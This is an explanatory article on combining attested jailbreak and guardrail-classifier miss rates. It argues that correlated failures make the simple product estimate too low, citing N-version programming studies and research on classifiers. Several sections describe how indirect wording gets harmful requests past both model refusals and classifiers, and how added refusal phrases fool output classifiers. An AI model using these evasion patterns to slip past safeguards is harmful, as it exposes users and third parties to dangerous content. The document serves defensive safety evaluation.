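# Combining the attested error rates of model refusals and guardrail classifiers when their failures are dependent

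## What do the two attested error rates state?

Organisations that build on large language models often assemble their applications from different suppliers' parts. One supplier provides the generator, the language model that answers users' requests. Another provides a guardrail classifier ("classifier" for short), a separate component that flags harmful requests or answers. Each supplier can test its own part and sign a statement of how often it fails, naming the component, its version and the test used. An error rate in such a statement is called an attested error rate. The integrator, the organisation that puts the parts together, then has two attested error rates, one for each part.

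The integrator wants to know how often the model and the guardrail classifier both fail on the same request. If neither supplier tested with the other's product, neither has measured this rate, and multiplying the two attested rates gives it only if the failures are uncorrelated. The two rates must also measure the same thing before they can be combined, and they may well not.

### From request to answer

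Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get into a neighbour's bank account. An input classifier first scores the request for harmfulness. If the score is above a preset threshold, the application blocks the request before it reaches the generator. Otherwise the generator either refuses or answers. An output classifier scores any answer, and the application withholds the answer if its score is too high. The user gets the instructions only if the input classifier misses the request, the generator answers it, and the output classifier misses the answer.

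The arithmetic is easiest for applications that have only one of the two classifiers. For example, an application might have a classifier that reads requests. The classifier and the generator are each tested separately on the same 1,000 harmful requests, so the generator also receives those the classifier would have blocked. Of the 1,000 requests, the generator answers 50 and the classifier fails to flag 100.

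The jailbreak rate, the share of harmful requests in a stated test that the generator answers, is then 5%. It counts every harmful request that gets an answer, even if the user needed no trick to get it. The miss rate, the share of harmful items in a stated test that the classifier does not flag, is 10%. A supplier may state the same result as a recall of 90%, the share that the classifier does flag. The joint failure rate, the share of harmful requests that the generator answers and the classifier does not flag, is still unknown, because the two counts don't show how many of the 50 answered requests are among the 100 unflagged ones.

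A fourth rate, the false alarm rate, is the share of harmless requests that the generator refuses or the classifier blocks, and measuring it requires a separate test on such requests. A miss rate means little without it, because a classifier that flags everything misses nothing but is useless. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, addressed this by setting every classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. At that setting, an application that receives a million similar harmless requests a day would block about 10,000 of them.

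### What the signed statement holds

An attestation is a signed claim about a piece of software, in a form that other software can check. The open-source project in-toto publishes a framework for such claims and ready-made formats for their content, called predicates. According to in-toto's code documentation, the predicate for test results has fields for an overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. It has no field for a rate, but a reader could calculate one if the supplier listed all thousand tests.

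Bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software, come closer. CycloneDX is one standard for them, and an in-toto attestation can carry a whole CycloneDX document as its predicate. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) shows where an error rate would go. A model's entry can hold a list of performance metrics. Each metric in the guide's examples has a type and a value, and some also have a "slice" (a named subset of the test) or a confidence interval. The entry also identifies the exact version of the model, for instance by the commit hash of its repository. None of the example metrics has a separate field for the grader, the threshold or the number of attempts per request, so a supplier would have to put these in the text of the type, as the guide does with "MMLU (5-shot)", or elsewhere in the document.

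SPDX, another bill-of-materials standard and a Linux Foundation project, has a looser structure. Its *metric* field stores each measurement as a key-value pair, such as the key "f1" (a score that combines precision and recall) with the value 0.4669192. But a companion field, *metricDecisionThreshold*, records the threshold used for each metric, which a reader needs to interpret a miss rate. The first release candidate of version 3.1, released in January 2026 (SPDX, 2026), still stores the metric as a dictionary entry.

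A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the number in it is right. An example in the CycloneDX guide gives a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as 58.2, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The explanation underneath reads "95% ±0.72", so somebody seems to have mistaken the confidence level for the score. With that margin, the interval should run from 57.48 to 58.92. If a supplier signed the faulty file, every signature check would still pass.

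The US cybersecurity agency CISA acknowledges this limit. Its 2026 minimum elements for software bills of materials add a field for a digital signature, but Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports that CISA regards full verification of accuracy as beyond their scope. CISA also added no AI-specific fields and pointed readers to separate guidance that the G7 published in May 2026. Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, due in autumn 2026, may help. CycloneDX promises that every determination in a 2.0 document will include the technique and tool used to make it, the confidence in it and the name of the party asserting it. An integrator could then at least see whether a rate came from the supplier or an outside auditor.

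### One pair of figures, field by field

Karne's paper describes its tests in much more detail than the metric fields above require, so its figures are good for practice, although nobody signed them. The generator is Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. Qwen3Guard is one of four classifiers in the study that read only the text of the request. A generator figure and a classifier figure from the paper are shown below.

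| Field | Generator's figure | Classifier's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Gemma-4-31B-IT | Qwen3Guard 8B |
| Requests | 647, in their original wording | the same 647, in a version that states the aim plainly |
| What counts as a failure | at least one of eight sampled responses complies | score below the threshold |
| Threshold | none | flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts |
| Grader | language-model judges, with a check by two human annotators | none needed: every request counts as harmful |
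| Result | 60 answered, or 9.3% | 89% flagged, so 11% missed |

The 9.3% and 11% rates should not be paired, although they look similar to the 5% and 10% in the example, because the requests behind them were worded differently. Karne took the 647 requests from three public test sets and had each one written at three levels of explicitness, with the same intent. The generator's rate on the plain version, 71 requests or 11.0%, is the one comparable to the 11%.

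That correction is small only because the plain version is close to how the test sets word their requests. When a request merely implies its aim, the generator answers 340 of the 647 (52.6%) and Qwen3Guard misses 60%. When the request states its aim as bluntly as possible, the generator answers 12 (1.9%) and Qwen3Guard misses about 1%. All these figures use the same models, intents and threshold. One supplier could therefore test a generator on blunt requests and attest 1.9%, while another tests a classifier on indirect ones and attests a 60% miss rate. Both would be honest, but their rates would apply to different kinds of request.

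The attested error rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. Karne counted a request as answered if any of eight responses complied, while another supplier might sample one response per request. The 60 requests with at least one compliant response account for between 60 and 480 of the 5,176 responses, so the share of single responses that complied is between 1.2% and 9.3%. Converting a single-attempt rate to an eight-attempt rate can be just as uncertain. If the 5% in the running example comes from one attempt per request, and every request has the same 5% chance on each independent attempt, eight attempts will get an answer to about 34% of requests. If the generator instead always answers the same 50 requests and no others, eight attempts still give 5%. An integrator cannot tell from the attested rate alone which case is closer to the truth.

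A miss rate changes with the threshold in much the same way. Karne selected 344 requests that the generator refused in the bluntest wording and answered in a softer one. Another of the classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the softer versions at a false alarm rate of 1% and 116 at 1.8%. If an integrator raises the threshold because customers complain about blocked requests, the attested error rates no longer describe the classifier it is running, even if the version and hash still match.

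The jailbreak rate also depends on what counts as an answer. Karne's judges sorted responses into complied, refused and deflected, and only the complied responses counted as answers. A separate pair of graders decided whether the answers to the 344 requests were harmful, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 requests, or 86%. A supplier who counts compliance will report a higher jailbreak rate than one who counts harmful content, from the same responses. If 86% of the 50 answers in the running example were harmful, the jailbreak rate would drop from 5% to 4.3% with no change to the generator.

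The version of a model can be hard to identify. The CycloneDX guide describes a single repository that holds several quantised copies of one model, which have less precise weights and run on cheaper hardware. An error rate measured on one copy may not hold for another. The instructions and tools around the model can also change its behaviour, so a jailbreak rate for the bare model is weak evidence about the same model behind the integrator's own system prompt. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI systems, Srivastava (2026) treats evidence as belonging to a configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. Evidence should also state the population, versions and period it covers. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method empirically, but an integrator can adopt this part of it without waiting for validation.

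The hardest mismatch to notice is in the denominators. The jailbreak rate is a share of requests, while an output classifier's miss rate is normally a share of harmful answers, because that classifier reads answers. In the running example, the generator refuses 950 of the 1,000 requests, which leaves only 50 harmful answers to test the classifier on. A supplier who reports 100 misses in 1,000 harmful answers must therefore have collected most or all of them from other models, and the integrator's generator may write quite differently. An input classifier avoids this problem because it reads requests. The example uses one so that both rates are shares of the same 1,000 requests.

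### How far the true rate may lie above the measured one

Even a perfectly matched pair of rates comes from a limited number of tests. A generator that answers none of 1,000 harmful requests has a measured jailbreak rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. The upper confidence limit is the true rate at which a result this good or better would have only a small stated probability, commonly 5%.

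For a test without failures the calculation is short. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no failures occur in 1,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%, and for 100 tests it is about 3%. The shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of tests, is close enough for most purposes. An upper limit as low as 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

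When there are failures, the equation has more terms, but the limit is still the value of p at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, has a 5% chance. The limit is about 6.3% for the 50 answers in 1,000 requests, where the observed rate is 5%, and about 11.7% for the 100 misses, where the observed rate is 10%. Srivastava lists binomial bounds, which include these limits, among the methods that already have precedent. A CycloneDX metric can record these limits in its confidence interval, but the interval in the guide's example has only a lower and an upper bound, so the supplier has to state the confidence level elsewhere.

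The limit covers only requests drawn from the same population as the test, and it assumes that the tests are independent. Counting each wording of a request as a separate test can inflate n. Karne's 647 requests in three wordings make 1,941 prompts, but the three wordings of a request are not independent tests, and Karne computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole requests instead of single wordings. A supplier who writes 100 requests, rewords each ten times and sees no failure in the 1,000 tests cannot claim the limit of 0.3%. If all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the test contains only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%.

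## Why does multiplying the two rates give the wrong answer?

In the running example, multiplying the jailbreak rate of 5% by the miss rate of 10% gives 0.5%, so about five of the 1,000 harmful requests should get past both. This figure, the product estimate, is right only if the classifier misses the same share of the answered requests as of all requests.

People often take this for granted. Practical guides recommend stacking safeguards on the ground that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

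### The chain rule

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one, times the chance of the other in the cases where the first has happened. For the generator and the classifier, this chain rule reads

joint failure rate = jailbreak rate × conditional miss rate,

where the conditional miss rate is the classifier's miss rate on only those requests that the generator answers. The rule needs no assumption about independence. The product estimate goes wrong because it puts the overall miss rate where the conditional one belongs.

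Suppose the classifier misses 25 of the 50 answered requests. The 1,000 requests then divide as follows.

| | Classifier misses | Classifier flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator answers | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Generator refuses | 75 | 875 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The conditional miss rate is 50%, so the joint failure rate is 5% × 50% = 2.5%, five times the product estimate. Both attested rates are still correct. The classifier's 10% miss rate is a weighted average of 50% on the requests the model answered and 7.9% on the requests it refused, which make up 95% of the test. But a miss on a refused request does no harm, so the integrator doesn't need the classifier for most of the requests in its test.

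The rule also works in the other order. In the finished application, the input classifier comes first, so the generator receives only the 100 harmful requests that the classifier missed, and it answers 25 of them. An integrator who attested a 5% jailbreak rate to its customers would therefore see a 25% rate on the harmful requests that reach the generator, even though nothing was wrong with the supplier's test. Multiplying that 25% by the classifier's 10% miss rate gives 2.5% again.

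### Phi and its maximum

A single number can express how far the failures depart from independence. For each request, we record the generator's result as 1 if it answers and 0 if it refuses, and the classifier's result as 1 if it misses the request and 0 otherwise. The averages of these values over all requests are the jailbreak rate p1 and the miss rate p2. The product of the two values for a request is 1 only if both components fail, so the average product is the joint failure rate.

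The covariance of the two records is this average minus p1·p2, which is also the error in the product estimate. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both records gives their correlation, and a record of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For yes-or-no records statisticians call this correlation phi (φ). Solving for the joint failure rate gives

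joint failure rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

In the running example, the square root in the formula for φ is about 0.065. The product estimate of 0.5% is 2 percentage points below the actual rate of 2.5%, so φ is 0.02 / 0.065, or about 0.31. If φ is 0, the product estimate is exact.

A correlation of φ = 0.1 is usually considered weak, but it raises the joint failure rate in the example to about 1.15%, more than double the product estimate. The relative effect is far larger for components that rarely fail. If each fails on 0.1% of requests, the product estimate is one in a million, but φ = 0.1 makes the joint rate about one in 10,000. Telling these two rates apart takes tens of thousands of tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software,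 no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

The formula requires both components to receive the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that they often don't, because some safeguards reword the prompt or add text to it before passing it on. The classifier in the example only blocks a request or lets it through unchanged, so the formula applies.

Correlations usually run up to 1, but φ can reach 1 only if the two records are identical. That is impossible here, since one contains 50 ones and the other 100. The greatest possible overlap is for all 50 answered requests to be among the 100 missed ones. The joint failure rate is then 5% and φ is 0.045 / 0.065, or about 0.69. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the general formula, in which p1 is the smaller of the two rates:

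maximum φ = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))).

The φ of 0.31 in the example is therefore 44% of its maximum, so the dependence is much stronger than 0.31 would suggest if the maximum were 1. This is why Yang reports both φ and its ratio to the maximum. When the two error rates are equal, the maximum is 1. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one of ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

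### Hard requests are hard for both

The failures of a generator and a classifier can be dependent even when their suppliers are unconnected, because some requests may be harder to recognise as harmful than others. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 requests are easy, 100 are hard, and failures are independent within each class.

| | 900 easy requests | 100 hard requests | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
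| Generator answers | 9 (1%) | 41 (41%) | 50 (5%) |
| Classifier misses | 45 (5%) | 55 (55%) | 100 (10%) |
| Both fail, on average | 0.45 | 22.55 | 23 (2.3%) |

The overall error rates are still 5% and 10%, but the joint failure rate is 2.3% and φ is about 0.28. Multiplying the two rates is correct within each class, but for the whole set it gives 0.5%, which is too low. Of the 50 requests that the generator answers, 41 are hard, so the classifier misses 46% of the 50 rather than 10%.

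The value of φ also depends on the mix of requests, so an integrator can't take it from one test set and use it for another. If only 1% of requests were hard, the same two components would have a φ of about 0.07. Even with φ this close to zero, the joint failure rate would be 0.275%, about 3.6 times the product estimate of 0.077%.

The NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general case for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result, a method called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee asked what happens even if the teams work in complete isolation. They defined the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the share of all programs people might write for the task that would fail on x.

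Pick two of these programs independently at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the product estimate. A variance is never negative, so the joint rate is at least as high as the product. The two are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

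They illustrated the result with two coins. Both coins have a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails in 26% of tosses, not the 25% that multiplying gives. The gap is much wider in an example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), where 99% of inputs never make any program fail and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two randomly chosen programs both fail on 0.37%. Squaring 0.58% gives 0.0034%, less than a hundredth of the true figure.

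A generator and a classifier are built differently, so the requests that are hard for one may not be as hard for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The joint rate then exceeds the product by the covariance of the two difficulties instead of the variance of one. In the 90/10 example, the two rates are 4 and 5 percentage points below their averages on easy requests, and 36 and 45 points above them on hard ones. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.45 = 0.018, which is the gap between the product, 0.5%, and the joint rate, 2.3%.

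The extension also weakens the conclusion, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Theory alone therefore doesn't prove that a generator and a classifier fail together more often than the product estimate implies. That depends on whether requests that are hard for one also tend to be hard for the other.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the best-known experiment on the question, Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests,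 with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter the same faults out of all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

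If the programs failed independently at these rates, two or more should fail together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

Some pairs were far more dependent than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If their failures were independent, we would expect fewer than one joint failure. Their φ is about 0.59, the maximum for those two rates, and the Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one. Another pair, with 9,656 and 1,149 failures, failed together on 15 inputs, compared with the 11 expected under independence.

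The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no fault in the specification. They later added in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. A generator and a classifier could likewise fail on the same request for different reasons.

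The experiment had angered supporters of N-version programming, and most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They complained that the programs were classroom work and had been tested too little. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the UCLA experiments had also used students. The 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing. One participant had more than ten years of professional programming experience, but that participant's program still failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student who had none.

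The critics also considered the task too small for the programs to differ much. The Virginia and Irvine programs averaged 554 lines, compared with 1,288 for the Pascal program in a later UCLA experiment. Knight and Leveson pointed out that both are tiny by industrial standards, and that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms that theirs had left to the programmers. That is a fair answer to UCLA, but it doesn't settle whether large programs would differ more.

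Finally, Avizienis and his colleagues argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiment had produced very few identical ones. This is the weakest objection, because programs can fail together without having identical faults, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test it, on 20 programs that teams at four universities had written by a method close to UCLA's. The group also rejected independence.

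Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, and their numbers can't be used to estimate φ for a language model and a classifier forty years later. But their experiment does show that having different people write two programs isn't enough to justify multiplying the programs' failure rates, even when those people are strangers working 3,000 miles apart.

### When the second layer does better, and when it is still worth having

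The joint failure rate can also be lower than the product estimate, when each component fails less often on the requests where the other fails more often. Suppose the generator answers 9% of one half of the requests and 1% of the other, while the classifier misses 2% of the first half and 18% of the second. The overall rates are again 5% and 10%. If failures are independent within each half, the joint failure rate is 0.18%, about a third of the product estimate, and φ is slightly negative.

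Two different ways of looking for the same fault could plausibly be negatively dependent, meaning that both miss it less often than the product of their miss rates implies. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, studied engineers checking one program twice. If the engineers use the same procedure both times, such as random testing, the chance that both checks miss a fault is never below the product, but it can be if they use two procedures that are good at finding different faults. Littlewood and colleagues thought negative dependence unlikely for separately written programs but more realistic for fault detection. Fault detection is the closer parallel here, because refusing a request and flagging it are both ways of detecting harm. A supplier could aim for negative dependence by training the classifier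 mainly on requests that the generator tends to answer.

An integrator shouldn't count on negative dependence, however. Most measurements on language-model systems so far show positive dependence, although Yang found almost none between a rule-based filter and language-model judges. The possible gain is also much smaller than the possible loss. With rates of 5% and 10%, negative dependence can put the joint rate at most 0.5 percentage points below the product, while positive dependence can put it up to 4.5 points above.

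The classifier is still useful under positive dependence. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, a second safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through. In the running example, the classifier blocks 25 of the 50 answered requests. This halves the harmful answers that reach users, although the product estimate implied a reduction of nine-tenths.

Knight and Leveson's programs showed the same pattern. Single programs failed at an average rate of 0.0007, while groups of three that voted on the result failed at an average rate of 0.00004 over many combinations, about 17 times lower. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

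The attested miss rate is therefore a poor guide to which classifier an integrator should buy. A competing product might miss 20% of all harmful requests, twice as many as the classifier in the example, but only 15 of the 50 that the generator answers. The joint failure rate would then be 1.5% instead of 2.5%. If both products have the same false alarm rate, the integrator should buy the competing product despite its higher attested miss rate.

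## How often do refusals and classifiers fail on the same requests?

To compare two classifiers this way, an integrator needs each one's conditional miss rate. Standard tests don't report it because they don't account for which requests the generator would answer. Karne measured it for seven classifiers. No one in that study adapted requests to get past the safeguards, so any overlap in failures comes from the requests themselves.

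### Refused and answered requests

All seven classifiers scored the same 647 requests in indirect, plain and blunt wording, each at a false alarm rate of 1%. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard read only the text of the request. The other three read the activations of the generator, Gemma, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. Two of these are activation probes, small classifiers trained on the activations. The third, Latent Guard, compares the activations with averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

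At every level of wording, every classifier flagged a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. With indirect wording, the ratio of the two shares ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. The 1.1 could be due to chance, but with plain wording gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones.

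A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the harmful requests that a model answers. AUROC, a common summary score, is the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Llama Guard 3 has an AUROC of 0.94 on the plainly worded requests, but it misses 65% of the harmful ones that Gemma answers.

Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm to check whether Gemma was simply answering the milder ones, which a classifier could reasonably let through. Pooled over the four text classifiers, the ratio was above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. Two human annotators also each read up to 200 answers to requests that Gemma had refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. One labelled 198 answers and rated all of them harmful, and the other rated 194 of 200 harmful.

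The gap also remained under other set-ups. When Karne let the text classifiers flag 10% of harmless prompts, their average ratio on indirect requests was still 1.7. When Qwen3-32B replaced Gemma as the generator, it answered 482 of the indirect requests rather than 340, and the ratios ran from 1.0 to 3.4. With a different collection of harmless chats, the original thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%, so Karne had to tighten them to get back to 1%, and every ratio grew.

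### The joint failure rate in Karne's data

Karne gives no joint failure rate for a whole level of wording, but it can be calculated with the chain rule. Gemma answered 71 of the 647 plainly worded requests, or 11.0%. Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of all the plain requests, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 2.5%, or about 16 requests. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 65% of the 71 requests Gemma answered, so the joint failure rate is 7.1%, or about 46 requests.

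The table below does the same for all seven classifiers, with plain wording. Its last two columns are arithmetic on Karne's rounded figures, not results from the paper.

| Classifier | Misses, all requests | Misses, answered requests | Product estimate | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 23% | 65% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 11% | 31% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 27% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
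| gpt-oss-safeguard | 26% | 61% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Linear probe | 21% | 65% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| Attention probe | 6% | 32% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Latent Guard | 28% | 72% | 3.1% | 7.9% |

The rate at which both the model and the classifier fail is between two and about five times the product of their separate failure rates. The attention probe has by far the lowest miss rate on all requests. WildGuard misses twice as many overall, but slightly fewer of the 71 requests that the model fails to refuse. That difference is only about four requests, so it may not hold up in a larger test.

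With blunt wording, Gemma answered only 12 requests, or 1.9%. Llama Guard 3 missed 6% of all the blunt requests, including six of the 12 that Gemma answered. The product estimate is 0.11%, but the joint failure rate is 0.93%, more than eight times as high. Because Gemma answered so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional miss rate is wide, from about 21% to 79%. Even 21% would be more than three times the overall miss rate.

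Multiplying the two error rates is most accurate for indirect wording, even though the ratio between Llama Guard 3's detection rates on refused and answered requests is largest there. Gemma answered 52.6% of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of all indirect requests and 96% of those Gemma answered, so the product estimate is 45% and the joint failure rate is 50%. The gap is small because a miss rate of 85% can't rise much further. The correlation φ, calculated from the rates at each level, is roughly 0.3 at all three, yet the product estimate is off by about one-eighth in one case and by a factor of eight in another.

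### Why softer wording gets past both

Karne argues that the generator and the classifiers fail on the same requests because they all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. When a user asks for the same thing in softer words, that sign is weaker, so the generator answers and the classifiers let the request through.

Karne took the average difference between Gemma's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then measured how far each request lay in that direction. This "harm reading" is measured in standard deviations over ordinary harmless prompts. Refused requests averaged 3.1 units in indirect wording and 4.9 in blunt wording, while answered requests stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level of bluntness. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, the reading fell by 3.8 units between the two versions.

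These readings also show why a classifier that uses the generator's activations doesn't help much. Latent Guard flags a request when its harm reading is above about 2.1, but the average reading for answered requests is below that at every level. Any classifier that relies on the same signal as the generator will tend to miss the requests the generator answers. Qwen3Guard is a separate model that doesn't use Gemma's activations, but its own harm reading fell by 2.1 units on the same 344 requests.

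A steering test, in which researchers change a model's activations directly, gives stronger evidence. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests. From the other half, Karne took the indirect requests that Gemma had answered and added this change to Qwen3Guard's activations for them, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests originally, 57% after a fifth of the average change was added, 91% after half, and all of them after the full change. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

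The change might have carried information about harm as well as bluntness, so Karne tested two more versions. With the part along Qwen3Guard's harm direction removed, 85% were still flagged at full strength. A change computed only from indirect and blunt wordings of harmless requests raised the share flagged to 96%. Bluntness alone seems able to make this classifier return "unsafe". Karne considers the test consistent with the explanation but not proof of it, because it covers one classifier and one kind of intervention, and information about harm may be stored elsewhere in the activations.

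In a test set with equal numbers of indirect, plain and blunt requests, Gemma would answer 22% and Llama Guard 3 would miss 38%. Multiplying these rates gives 8%, but both would fail on about 20% of requests. φ would be about 0.56, compared with 0.3 within each level of wording. Differences in wording between the levels therefore account for much of the dependence in the mixed set, but not all of it.

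### Adding another classifier

The usual remedy for a weak classifier is to add a second one and block any request that either flags. Karne tried all 21 pairs of classifiers on the 344 requests. Adding WildGuard to the best single classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, cut the misses from 153 to 108. But gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 at the pair's false alarm rate of 1.8%.

At a combined false alarm rate of 1%, the pair missed 163 requests, which erased the gain. Averaging the two scores instead reduced the misses to 133, but averaging did not beat the best single classifier for any of the other 20 pairs. Blocking a request whenever any of the seven classifiers flagged it, also at a combined false alarm rate of 1%, left 184 misses.

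Dependence between the classifiers explains only a little of this. The bigger problem is that each classifier misses so many of the 344 requests on its own. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence would predict, but never by more than 23 requests. This fits the previous section's model of easy and hard requests. Gemma answered all 344 requests in some wording, so most of the easy ones are already excluded, and failures among hard requests can be nearly independent.

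False alarms in Karne's pairs of classifiers overlapped less than an integrator would like, since more overlap means fewer harmless requests flagged in total. Two classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless requests would together flag 1.99% if their false alarms were independent, and Karne's pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found much more overlap in their stack of safeguards. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one, compared with the 81% expected under independence. However, the assembled stack refused 83% because the safeguards also affected one another.

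### Retraining the classifier

Training worked much better than stacking. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. Before training, Qwen3Guard flagged 24% of the indirect test requests that Gemma answers. Training on the requests in their original wording raised this to 42%, and training on all three wordings raised it to 98%.

The classifier that caught 98% also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.6%. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples. Karne then added harmless requests in the same three wordings. False alarms on indirect requests fell to 1.1%, and the classifier still caught 89% of the answered test requests. By the chain rule, the joint failure rate on the indirect test requests would drop from about 41% to about 6%.

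Retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The original classifier flagged 0.4% of a test set of such requests, and the retrained one flagged 9.4%. Adding safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data barely reduced these false alarms and eliminated the improvement on harmful requests from other test sets. When Karne added the same prompts to the version trained only on original wording, that version caught just 4% of the answered test requests.

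Karne got better results by including harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels of wording in the mixture, and penalising the classifier for changing its scores on harmless text. This halved false alarms on the alarming-word test to 4.8%, and the classifier still caught 88% of the answered requests, but it became worse at catching harmful requests phrased as persuasion. The same method raised the share of answered requests that Llama Guard 3 caught from 5% to 90%, but also raised its false alarms on alarming words from 1.6% to 13.3%.

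All these versions have the same 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chats, because Karne reset the threshold after each round of training. An integrator who compared only that attested rate wouldn't see the extra false alarms. A company whose users often ask programming questions might notice them quickly.

### Output classifiers and refusal phrases

Karne's classifiers all judge the request alone. An output classifier also reads the generator's answer, so it may depend less on how the user worded the request, but it can learn its own shortcut. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added refusal phrases to harmful answers without changing the harmful content. For some answers, this changed a classifier's verdict from harmful to harmless.

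The size of the effect varied widely among the nine classifiers tested, and smaller versions of a classifier were usually more affected than larger ones. Refusal phrases affected two classifiers from Nvidia's Nemotron family barely more than other added sentences did.

Training data are a likely cause. Developers often collect safe answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". A classifier trained on such data can score well by recognising refusals instead of checking for harm. The Nemotron classifiers were trained on Aegis2, which has a wider range of safe answers, including some that explain a danger or steer the user elsewhere. The evidence is only a correlation between training sets and behaviour, because nobody trained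 the same classifier on both sets.

Feng and colleagues also found a way to reduce these failures without retraining the whole model. They switched off a small set of internal components linked to the shortcut. This cut the failures caused by a refusal phrase at the start of an answer by about 79% on average, with little change in ordinary accuracy.

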